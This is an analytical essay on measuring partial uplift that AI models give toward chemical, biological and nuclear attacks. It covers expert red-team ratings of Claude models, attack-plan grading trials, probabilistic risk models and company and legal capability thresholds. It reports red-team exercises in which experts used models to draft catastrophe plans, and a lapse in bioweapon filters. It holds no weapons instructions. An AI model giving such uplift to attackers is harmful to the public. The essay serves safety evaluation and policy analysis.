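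Mythos Preview's median uplift rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It would treat ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from at least three experts, as a sign that the model could help with new weapons.

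The scenarios in these exercises are much larger than Amazon's. The chemical ones had to involve more than 3,000 casualties, thirty times Amazon's minimum, and the biological ones had to be significantly worse than COVID-19. A plan rated 1 for feasibility has large gaps, but the rating doesn't measure how much harm someone would do by trying it anyway. They might hurt nobody, or they might hurt several hundred people and still fall far short of the scenario.

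In a separate trial, ten biologists each had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a plan for a biological catastrophe. The benchmark was at least one plan that outside graders judged both credible and heavily assisted by the model, and no plan met it. Looking for one outstanding plan suits this kind of risk better than taking an average, since one capable attacker is enough, but it requires many more participants. If one user in twenty could produce such a plan, a group of ten would include no such user about 60% of the time.

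### Results for newer models

Anthropic doesn't list the critical-failure trial among its evaluations for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, or Mythos 5.1, released in September. So outsiders can't tell from those documents whether the average has fallen below 4.3.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a different trial with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational specialist and someone skilled at using language models. The results are a clear example of partial uplift. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but the graders found that every plan had critical gaps that would have stopped it.

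The closest successor to the Mythos Preview results is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which uses the same two red-team scales. Biology experts again gave a median uplift rating of 2. Experts who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 equal or lower. Two of the chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Anthropic also ran the exercise for the first time with its own STEM fellows, who had scientific training but were not on the expert panel. Their plans were rated only marginally feasible.

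Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risk. The newest results are for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The tasks seem to have been ordinary research, not attack planning, so the results are indirect evidence about weapons.

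Time saved and feasibility measure different kinds of help. A model can save someone two or three weeks and leave them with a plan that won't work. The saved time is still useful to an attacker, who can use it for another attempt, and more attempts mean more expected harm if any of them can succeed. But a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 suggests that the saving is mostly in reading and analysis. Estimates of time saved also vary greatly with the task. For a plant-disease exercise with Mythos 5, graders had put the average at 72.5 working days.

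Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, but he doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance and complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. That complaint applies less to the critical-failure trial, for which Anthropic had published a benchmark, 1.8, that anyone could check. Replacing that trial with ratings that have no clear benchmark makes it harder to see how close a model has come to changing the decision.

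### How much weight the grades can bear

The most obvious objection to grading attack plans is that nobody carries them out. Amazon's researchers acknowledge this limitation but call it unavoidable, since no one could ethically run an attack to check the grades. Anthropic similarly warns that a wide gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out successfully. The UK AI Security Institute partly addresses the problem by checking selected plans in a laboratory, but it can do this only for tasks that are safe to perform.

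For novices, expert grades probably tend to overstate what AI adds, because the gains in laboratory trials have been much smaller than the gains on paper. For crude attacks, the grades could be wrong in either direction. An attacker might ruin a good plan, or might start with a bad one and either fix it or give up on the original aim and do something simpler that no expert graded.

Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because if experts are too optimistic about every plan, the error largely cancels when one group's average is subtracted from another's. Amazon's test for material uplift compares groups this way. Its reliability test compares the experts' raw percentages with historical rates, so it would keep the full error.

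Disagreement among the experts suggests that the percentages are unreliable. The technical experts put the chance of mass casualties from the assisted biological plans at 2.6% on average, and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure. With the higher figure, the biological plans would have easily exceeded the 4% casualty threshold and missed the 26% delivery threshold by one percentage point.

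Amazon's use of the lower estimate is defensible if one panel judged only the scientific obstacles and the other only the operational ones. An attack has to overcome both, so its chance of success can't be higher than the lower estimate. But the instructions asked both panels to judge the whole plan. If they did, their answers to the same question differed by a factor of more than seven, and the lower one is simply more reassuring.

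Small panels are a bigger problem for Anthropic than for Amazon, which had 67 experts and at least four ratings for every plan. The Mythos Preview red-teaming involved just over a dozen people, and the chemistry ratings Anthropic describes for Mythos 5.1 came from three. When two of three experts rate a model as comparable to a specialist and the other finds it useless, the median is 3 and the average is 2, and neither figure shows how the experts disagreed. The experts may have tried different things, or one of them may have been much worse at using the model. It would take a larger panel to find out.

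Red-team ratings are also more subjective than Amazon's grades, because the experts know they are using a model and are judging help they received themselves. For Mythos 5, Anthropic notes that the red-teamers graded the feasibility of their own scenarios. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them pointed out that this might be partly an illusion, since people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. If so, the ratings will be too high where a novice would depend on the model most.

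Counting critical failures avoids much of this. The graders work from a fixed list and don't have to estimate probabilities, so two of them should usually reach similar totals. But somebody must first judge which failures are critical. If the list includes a mistake that a determined person could work around, every protocol containing it will look further from success than it is. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic acknowledges a related difficulty with one of its automated biology tests, whose scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not.

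The cost of expert grading limits how far anyone can improve on this, since good graders are scarce and each plan takes them a long time. Amazon's researchers suggest letting AI models score the plans first and having experts check the scores. That would make larger trials affordable and perhaps allow more questions about outcomes below the casualty floor. The method would need careful checking against all-human grading, because an AI grader might overlook the same errors as the model that helped write the plan.

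## Forecasts and risk models that weigh likelihood against severity

A grade for a written plan captures only part of the danger, which also depends on how many people would try and how much harm would follow. Twenty years ago, analysts of nuclear terrorism built models to combine such judgements, and AI developers and forecasters now make similar estimates for biological weapons.

### Bunn's chain of probabilities

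The method comes from engineering. In the 1970s, engineers studying reactor safety began to trace each path to an accident and estimate the probability of every step, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Bunn (2006) reasoned about terrorists in much the same way in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*.

Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, starts with the number of groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of succeeding. Each group has a yearly probability of trying to acquire a weapon or the material for one. For a single attempt,

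chance of an attack = chance of acquisition × chance of making a workable explosive × chance of delivering and detonating it.

In Bunn's numerical example, these three chances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, so an attempt leads to an attack 5.6% of the time. Two groups, each with a 30% chance of trying in a given year, make 0.6 attempts a year on average. The yearly probability of at least one attack is 1 − 0.944^0.6, or about 3.4%, and the probability over ten years is 29%. Bunn multiplies the ten-year probability by a consequence of $4 trillion to get an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade.

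Bunn's model has no separate category for a device that works badly. Its second factor is the chance of obtaining something that "would in fact detonate", and every attack costs the same $4 trillion. A weak explosion therefore counts in full if it qualifies as a detonation, and not at all otherwise. Counting it in full fits Bunn's wording better and agrees with the official view that even a low-yield device would be a catastrophe. It is also more reasonable than it seems, because the $4 trillion includes part of the economic and political aftermath, which might not shrink in proportion to the yield. Governments punished North Korea before they knew how small its explosion had been.

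Because the model is so simple, it can't measure the effect of help that only improves the weapon. If such help turned a weak device into a strong one without changing the chance of an explosion, every number in Bunn's calculation would stay the same.

Anyone who uses a single consequence figure also has to decide what sort of weapon it describes. In a passage quoted in *The Nuclear Assumptions*, the terrorism scholar Brian Michael Jenkins complained that analysts had moved from early estimates in the tenths of a kiloton to assuming a ten-kiloton bomb. "The worst case has become the baseline assessment," he wrote. The early estimates were below even the minimum yield that the National Academy of Sciences calculated for a competent builder, so the choice of a typical device can change the assumed yield by a factor of ten or more.

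### Levi's many chances to fail

Michael Levi, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used a similar chain to argue against fixating on the worst case. His book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) starts from the fact that plotters must succeed at every stage, while the defence needs to succeed at only one. Levi calls this "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", meaning that whatever can go wrong for the plotters might well go wrong, as Potter explains in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*.

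In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Levi stressed that small obstacles add up under this law. A plot with ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success, has a 35% chance of being completed. If the chance at each stage falls to 85%, the total drops to 20%. By the same arithmetic, an AI model that helps a little at every stage could do more for an attacker than one that helps a great deal at a single stage.

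Levi also thought that poor odds might stop some groups from trying, because many terrorist organisations dislike failure. Bunn similarly assumed that a group's yearly chance of making an attempt depends on how it rates its prospects. So a chatbot that made people overconfident could lead to more attempts, including more bad ones, without making any of them more likely to succeed.

It is less clear how Levi would treat a bad result. In The Phoenix's *Know nukes* (2007), he said planners should consider everything from likely but minor threats to unlikely but terrible ones. But the differences he went on to describe were between attackers, in their skills, routes and appetite for risk. Potter notes that Levi's book is about high-consequence nuclear terrorism and leaves out radiological threats, which are more probable and less harmful. Potter also finds that Levi never defines the less-than-worst-case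 threats planners are supposed to prepare for.

In the Murphy's law argument, as Potter and the Wilson Center describe it, a plot ends either in a successful detonation or in failure. This fits the early stages, where a mistake usually stops the attempt. At the last stage, a mistake could weaken the explosion without preventing it, and an analyst who counted that as a failed plot would be treating a disaster as a success for the defence.

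### From uplift to risk at Anthropic

AI developers can measure uplift on a task, but they must then work out how it affects the rest of the chain. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

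| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift multiple of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards as a precaution, also citing worrying results from other tests. Every participant's plan had critical failures, so the scores that contributed to this decision measured only partial progress on paper.

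The uplift multiple compares scores, not the chances of a successful attack. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The system card doesn't describe that model, so outsiders can't tell whether the model gives any weight to a weapon that works badly.

The upper threshold, a multiple of 5, was also impossible to reach, because the internet group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from the Claude users would have given a multiple of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was impossible too if it means the difference between the two average scores. A model could have passed the lower threshold if its users had averaged just over 70%. With such small groups, though, the multiple is very imprecise. Moving the internet group's average to either end of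 its 13-point margin, while leaving Opus 4's score unchanged, gives multiples from 1.7 to 5.3.

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are imperfect proxies and mentions an eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 that found no uplift. A footnote adds that the company's staff debate how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

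Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still lists 2.8 as the threshold for stricter safeguards. But it gives the trial result for Opus 4, because Anthropic had not rerun the trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The company now applies the stricter safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means the public has no multiple for any of the stronger models.

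The February report distinguishes two levels of severity, both near the top of the scale. One category covers known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups. The other covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty.

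Among known weapons, Anthropic gives priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It ranks chemical weapons lower because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to detect them first. This ranking treats smaller attacks mainly as steps towards a catastrophe and gives little weight to the harm each would do by itself.

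Anthropic also left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the report's main analysis, reasoning that access to materials limits them more than knowledge does. That may be right, but radiological weapons were the only domain in which Amazon's graders found material uplift.

### What a single cut-off hides

Surveys can ask people directly for the probability of a disaster, without separate estimates for each stage. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain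 safeguards.

A cut-off at 100,000 deaths is practical because everyone would know whether such an epidemic had happened, even if its cause was disputed, whereas small attacks can go unrecognised. It also focuses forecasters on the events that worry governments most.

But the cut-off discards a lot of information. A forecaster who expects AI to cause several outbreaks with 5,000 deaths each could give the same answer as one who expects no outbreaks at all. An epidemic that killed 100 million people would also count the same as one that killed 100,001. The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could mean five times as many outbreaks of every size, or the same number of outbreaks with more of them becoming very large. Harm from smaller outbreaks would grow fivefold in the first case but might not grow at all in the second.

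Cut-offs can be lower than this. American nuclear weapons engineers follow a safety rule that, in one specified kind of accident, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Almost any nuclear explosion would exceed that yield. The engineers could set such a strict standard because they were assessing weapons they had designed themselves, whereas forecasters know far less about what a stranger might attempt.

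### Whether the extreme cases are enough

Modellers have good reason to concentrate on the worst events, which may account for nearly all the expected harm. A 0.3% yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths averages at least 300 deaths a year. Binder's database of CBRN terrorism records 546 deaths over 35 years, or about 16 a year. The comparison is rough, since the database covers only ideologically motivated attackers and the survey covers anything humans cause, but the first figure is nearly twenty times the second, which leaves plenty of room for error.

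Anthropic also weighs likelihood against severity when it puts pandemics first despite expecting few attempts, and it cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Bunn calculated that even a 1% chance of a nuclear attack over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. According to a 2018 NDU Press article, the investor Warren Buffett thought nuclear terrorism was virtually inevitable and barred his companies from insuring against it.

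People who disagree about the odds of an attack can still agree that the risk should be taken seriously. In *More Nuclear Terrorism*, Lewis quotes a debate about those odds between Levi and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar who considered the danger much greater than Levi did. Both said that the exact probability hardly mattered, because even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. Lewis wonders what they were arguing about, and suggests that probabilistic models are useful only for deciding where to put resources.

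Considering only the most extreme outcomes may not be enough to evaluate partial uplift. Pandemics could account for most of the expected harm in the world while most of the harm that a particular AI model adds comes from cruder attacks. A model too weak to help anyone cause a pandemic might still help someone hurt fifty people.

The argument also depends on the probability that is hardest to estimate. If the yearly chance of a 100,000-death epidemic were 0.003% instead of 0.3%, it would add only three deaths a year to the average, fewer than recorded attacks already cause. The case for modelling only the extreme case is strongest for contagious diseases, since an outbreak can keep growing long after the attack. It is weaker for chemical weapons, where Anthropic itself expects catastrophic harm to require many smaller attacks.

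### Too few outcomes to check

Bunn says that nobody can reliably calculate the risk of nuclear terrorism. Informed observers had put the chance of an attack on a major city within ten years at anywhere from 1% to 50%. Bunn knew of only three to six attempts by terrorists to acquire a nuclear weapon or material in the previous fifteen years. The National Academies make a similar point about black markets. Police and researchers can learn from thousands of drug deals, but sellers who really have weapons-usable material are rare, and so are real buyers.

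Bunn cites earlier work showing that the choice of a model's structure typically introduces far more uncertainty than the values of its inputs, but does not try to measure that uncertainty. Whether to allow for one level of harm or several is a structural choice, so better estimates of the existing inputs wouldn't correct a wrong choice.

Even plain mistakes are hard to catch. Bunn calculates that a modest counterterrorism effort would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%, but the calculation uses the 3.4% yearly probability where the formula calls for the 5.6% chance per attempt. With the correct figure, the risk falls only to about 15%. Readers can find this mistake by redoing the calculation, but they couldn't find it by checking the result against a record of attacks.

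No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the twenty years since Bunn's article. If the yearly risk had stayed at 3.4%, the chance of going that long without an attack would have been about 50%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, it would have been 98%. The absence of an attack therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about two, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 34.

A forecast is even harder to score when it is conditional. In the Belfer Center's *nuclear attack worst case reality*, Allison restates a prediction from 2004 that a nuclear attack by terrorists was more likely than not by 2014 if governments did no more than they were already doing. No attack came, but governments did do more, improving security at many sites and removing all weapons-usable material from many countries. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the warning worked or was exaggerated.

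People can check some of the intermediate steps in forecasts about AI. Most of the experts in the 2025 survey expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters then overestimated how much models of that generation would help novices in Active Site's laboratory. An estimate of epidemic risk depends on both test scores and practical help, and the forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, so it is hard to know whether to raise or lower the estimate.

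## Where company policies and laws draw the line

AI developers can't put off decisions about safeguards until the forecasts improve. Most of the largest developers have published a capability threshold for weapons, a level of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written their own definitions. Anyone applying these texts has to know who the attacker is, how much the model helps, how much harm could follow and how sure the developer must be. The texts differ widely on these points, which determine whether a crude weapon counts.

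### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for weapons, one of which covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The weapon must also have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

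Anthropic's other threshold covers new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. To meet it, a model must replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could carry out the whole project without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that made one hard stage easier might count as significant help with a known weapon, but it wouldn't meet the threshold for a new weapon unless it enabled the team to complete the project.

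Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI uses "novices" to mean people with some basic relevant training, so they are closer to Anthropic's science graduates than to complete beginners. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats or could do the whole job without people.

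OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with new weapons against the AI models of 2023. A baseline fixed in the past keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) instead compares a model with other publicly available research and tools, which keep improving.

Amazon's threshold has three parts. The model must give expert-level, interactive instruction, the instruction must provide material uplift, and a non-expert must be able to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon as a result. This is why Amazon's researchers tested attack plans for quality of instruction, uplift and reliability. The word "reliably" sets a high bar, because an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of hurting people is dangerous but would not meet it.

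Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is closer to an expected-harm calculation. Under version 3, from September 2025, a model reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm at a severe scale. The previous version referred to a mass-casualty event. A degraded attack can therefore contribute, but how much depends on what the company counts as severe.

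Meta had the most explicit category for partial uplift. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta classed a model as "Critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and as "High" if it gave significant uplift towards such a scenario without making it possible. Meta said it would not release a High model until it had reduced the risk. But both categories applied only to catastrophic scenarios, so help with part of a smaller attack didn't qualify.

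### What the laws count

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to them. The casualty floor therefore determines which risks a company has to write about, but doesn't by itself stop a release.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few specified ways, including expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Beginner-level advice isn't enough, even if the harm would reach that scale. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarises the definition as a list, with death or serious injury to 50 or more people and expert-level help with a CBRN weapon as separate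 items, but the statute combines them.

Legislators lowered the harm threshold while writing the bill. An early California Assembly committee analysis described it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But other changes narrowed the bill. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits planned for 2030, and added exemptions, including one for risks from information that people could already find in substantially similar form outside an AI model.

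That exemption puts a baseline into law. It works for a model that merely repeats a textbook, but it is harder to apply to one that gathers scattered public facts and fits them to one person's problem. Each fact might be public even though the combination is not, and experts who tested Anthropic's models found this kind of synthesis to be one of the models' main strengths.

New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of the text with California's, including its lower threshold. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

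The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets no minimum number of casualties. It covers CBRN risks in which a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve. The impact criterion is unusual in that it includes help that makes a weapon more harmful without making an attack more likely to succeed. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism could not account for such help.

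Companies that sign the code set their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so they could still choose a high floor. Under the AI Act's reporting rules, however, an incident can be serious if it leads to one person's death. Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

| Text | Attacker | Degree of help | Severity | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
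| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | A strong argument that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Replaces leading specialists for the whole project | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | A similar argument, to a higher standard |
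| OpenAI, High level | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help that enables a known threat | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Added expected harm at a severe scale | A review of the safety case before release |
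| Meta, 2025, Critical level | Depends on the scenario | Uniquely enables the whole scenario | Catastrophic, with no figure | Meta's assessment of the remaining risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | Non-experts | Expert-level instruction and material uplift | A weapon that a non-expert can reliably make and use | Appropriate safeguards before release |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone | Expert-level assistance | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A foreseeable and material risk |
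| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Anyone | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU code of practice | Malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers or significantly greater impact | No casualty figure | The company's own criteria, with a safety margin |

The last column is the vaguest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, calls OpenAI's standard for safeguards "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The same complaint applies to Anthropic's "strong argument". Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

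The wording also leaves room for dispute over which kind of partial help counts. In May 2025, one Anthropic document described the threshold for known weapons in two ways, as help to "create/obtain and deploy" them and as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Help with a single stage plainly meets the "or" version. The current policy uses "and", so a developer could argue that the attacker has to get through every stage.

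### Two standards inside one company

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its voluntary policy to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It notes that laws such as SB 53 define the term with specific numbers, and it deals with those in separate documents.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In it, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover only chemical and biological ones. So an attack with radiological material that killed 60 people would meet the compliance definition, but it would fall well short of destabilising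 global systems and outside the voluntary policy's weapons thresholds.

OpenAI is in much the same position. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for deaths and grave injuries, and at least 200 times California's for economic damage.

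A company can properly keep its most expensive precautions for the worst dangers and still tell regulators about lesser ones. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety measures also cover many smaller harms. Anthropic (2026) went further and recommended the lower standard to legislators, in a proposal for federal law that favoured a definition in line with SB 53.

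Readers may not know which standard a reassuring sentence refers to. When Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, the system card gave both definitions in a footnote. The risk of global destabilisation can be low while the risk of an attack that kills 60 people is much higher. Evidence that the first risk is low may not show that the second is, because most published trials used scenarios far larger than an attack of that size.

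Small differences in wording also affect which attacks count. The Tokyo underground attack would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths but could exceed California's, depending on how many of the injuries counted as serious. It would reach OpenAI's threshold only if thousands of the injuries counted as grave. No other attack in Binder's database comes close to the number of victims OpenAI's threshold requires.

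California applies its threshold to each incident separately, so ten attacks that each seriously injured 20 people would all fall below it, even though they would hurt 200 people in total. Anthropic thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably be a series of attacks like this.

The money test may cover some attacks that the casualty test misses. A crude attack that killed nobody could still close buildings or contaminate a district, and the damage could exceed $1 billion. Evaluators have given this possibility little attention. Amazon's experts, for example, estimated casualties but not costs.

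The choice of casualty floor matters most for chemical and radiological attacks. It hardly matters for nuclear weapons, since even a low-yield explosion in a city would exceed every floor in the table.

### Safeguards without a verdict

Companies also have to decide what to do when test results are unclear. Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 was the baseline, and Level 3 added systems that block dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft of the model.

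Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules had required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The company thought it could do this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, but it could not for Opus 4. Opus 4 was clearly better at some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

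In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed Level 3, though it had ruled out the need for Level 4. It explained that working out whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it, and that it might return to Level 2 if further study showed the model was safe enough.

Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger protections after Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. It wanted them ready in time and expected the first version to need repairs. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, thought the decision could influence the rest of the industry if the company didn't suffer financially for it.

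This approach suits partial uplift well because it requires the company to act when it cannot exclude the danger. Better partial plans were therefore reason enough to act, whereas a rule triggered only by a plan free of critical failures would have required nothing. The IAEA had used similar logic when it based its safeguards on the possibility of an explosion that nobody could exclude.

OpenAI has since made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In a later announcement about computer hacking, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability for a new model, although it had rated earlier models only High.

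The drawbacks of precaution depend on the safeguards. Anthropic accepted that its filters would block some legitimate work and expected them to add a moderate amount of computing. Delaying a whole release would have been a much greater burden, and a company facing that choice might be less willing to take precautions when it was unsure of the risk.

A rule of this kind also can't be used to distinguish between models once they all fail it. A developer that can't rule out the danger for one model is unlikely to rule it out for a stronger one, and has little reason to pay for a trial that would resolve the question. Anthropic, for example, didn't repeat the Opus 4 trial for Opus 4.6.

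### From levels to risk reports

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, staff tried to show whether each test ruled a threshold in or out, and the answer determined which set of safeguards the model needed. Staff must still say whether models have crossed the thresholds, but Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months that judges the overall risk by considering its models, its safeguards and the likely attackers together.

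Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. It found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. It also concluded that one company can't keep the total risk from AI low if its competitors continue without protections, so it separated the measures it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that for chemical and biological weapons Anthropic still commits to at least Level 3 protections, whatever its competitors do.

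In its first risk report under the new approach, Anthropic said that its models with Level 3 protections might have reached the threshold for known weapons, but that it was highly uncertain whether they had. It was uncertain because it didn't know how skilled attackers would be, because experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on knowledge, and because its tests used harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. It still rated the overall risk very low because it thought its safeguards would keep most attackers from using what the models could do.

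By April, Anthropic was saying that it might give less detail on whether a model had passed a threshold when the safeguards were already sufficient, because that question had become "less load-bearing". This is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but less helpful to outsiders studying partial uplift, who need the omitted detail to judge how much the model helps.

An analyst making an overall judgement can consider factors that a pass/fail threshold ignores, including modest help at several stages and a smaller attack that is more likely to happen. A risk report also covers failures that no capability test would find, such as missing safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in which its biological filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.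 The company also downgraded its February verdict.

The same episode shows the weakness of the method. Anthropic based its February rating partly on safeguards that were not working everywhere, and readers had no way to know this. A rating such as "very low but not negligible" has no number, so nobody can say afterwards that it was wrong by a factor of ten. Under the old system, outsiders could at least compare a published score with a published threshold, even if the threshold was poor.

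Outside review could help, but Anthropic's policy guarantees it only in limited circumstances. A report must have an outside reviewer if it covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out important information. A worrying result on weapons wouldn't trigger a review by itself, although the trust that helps oversee the company can request one.

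The new approach still includes precaution. Webull carried a report that Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed a threshold for significantly assisting people who seek chemical or biological weapons. As in May 2025, this is a decision about safeguards and doesn't measure how much the models would help.

### The argument over lower thresholds

A threshold can be lowered to include less severe outcomes or smaller amounts of help from AI. People who want policies to cover crude weapons mostly want less severe outcomes included, but many of the objections are to including smaller amounts of help.

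A threshold that counts smaller amounts of help can cover many existing models, as Anthropic found. Until May 2026, its threshold for new weapons referred to a model that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that under "a very literal reading" of those words, that model and many others already gave significant help by making people more productive. It argued that the threshold was instead meant to mark a large change in what attackers could do, similar to having a world-leading expert always available.

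The objection has merit because almost any useful scientific tool helps a weapons team a little. A model that summarises papers well will save time for vaccine researchers and for the rare team with bad intentions. If that counts as crossing the threshold, every capable model crosses it, and the threshold no longer distinguishes the models that need more protection.

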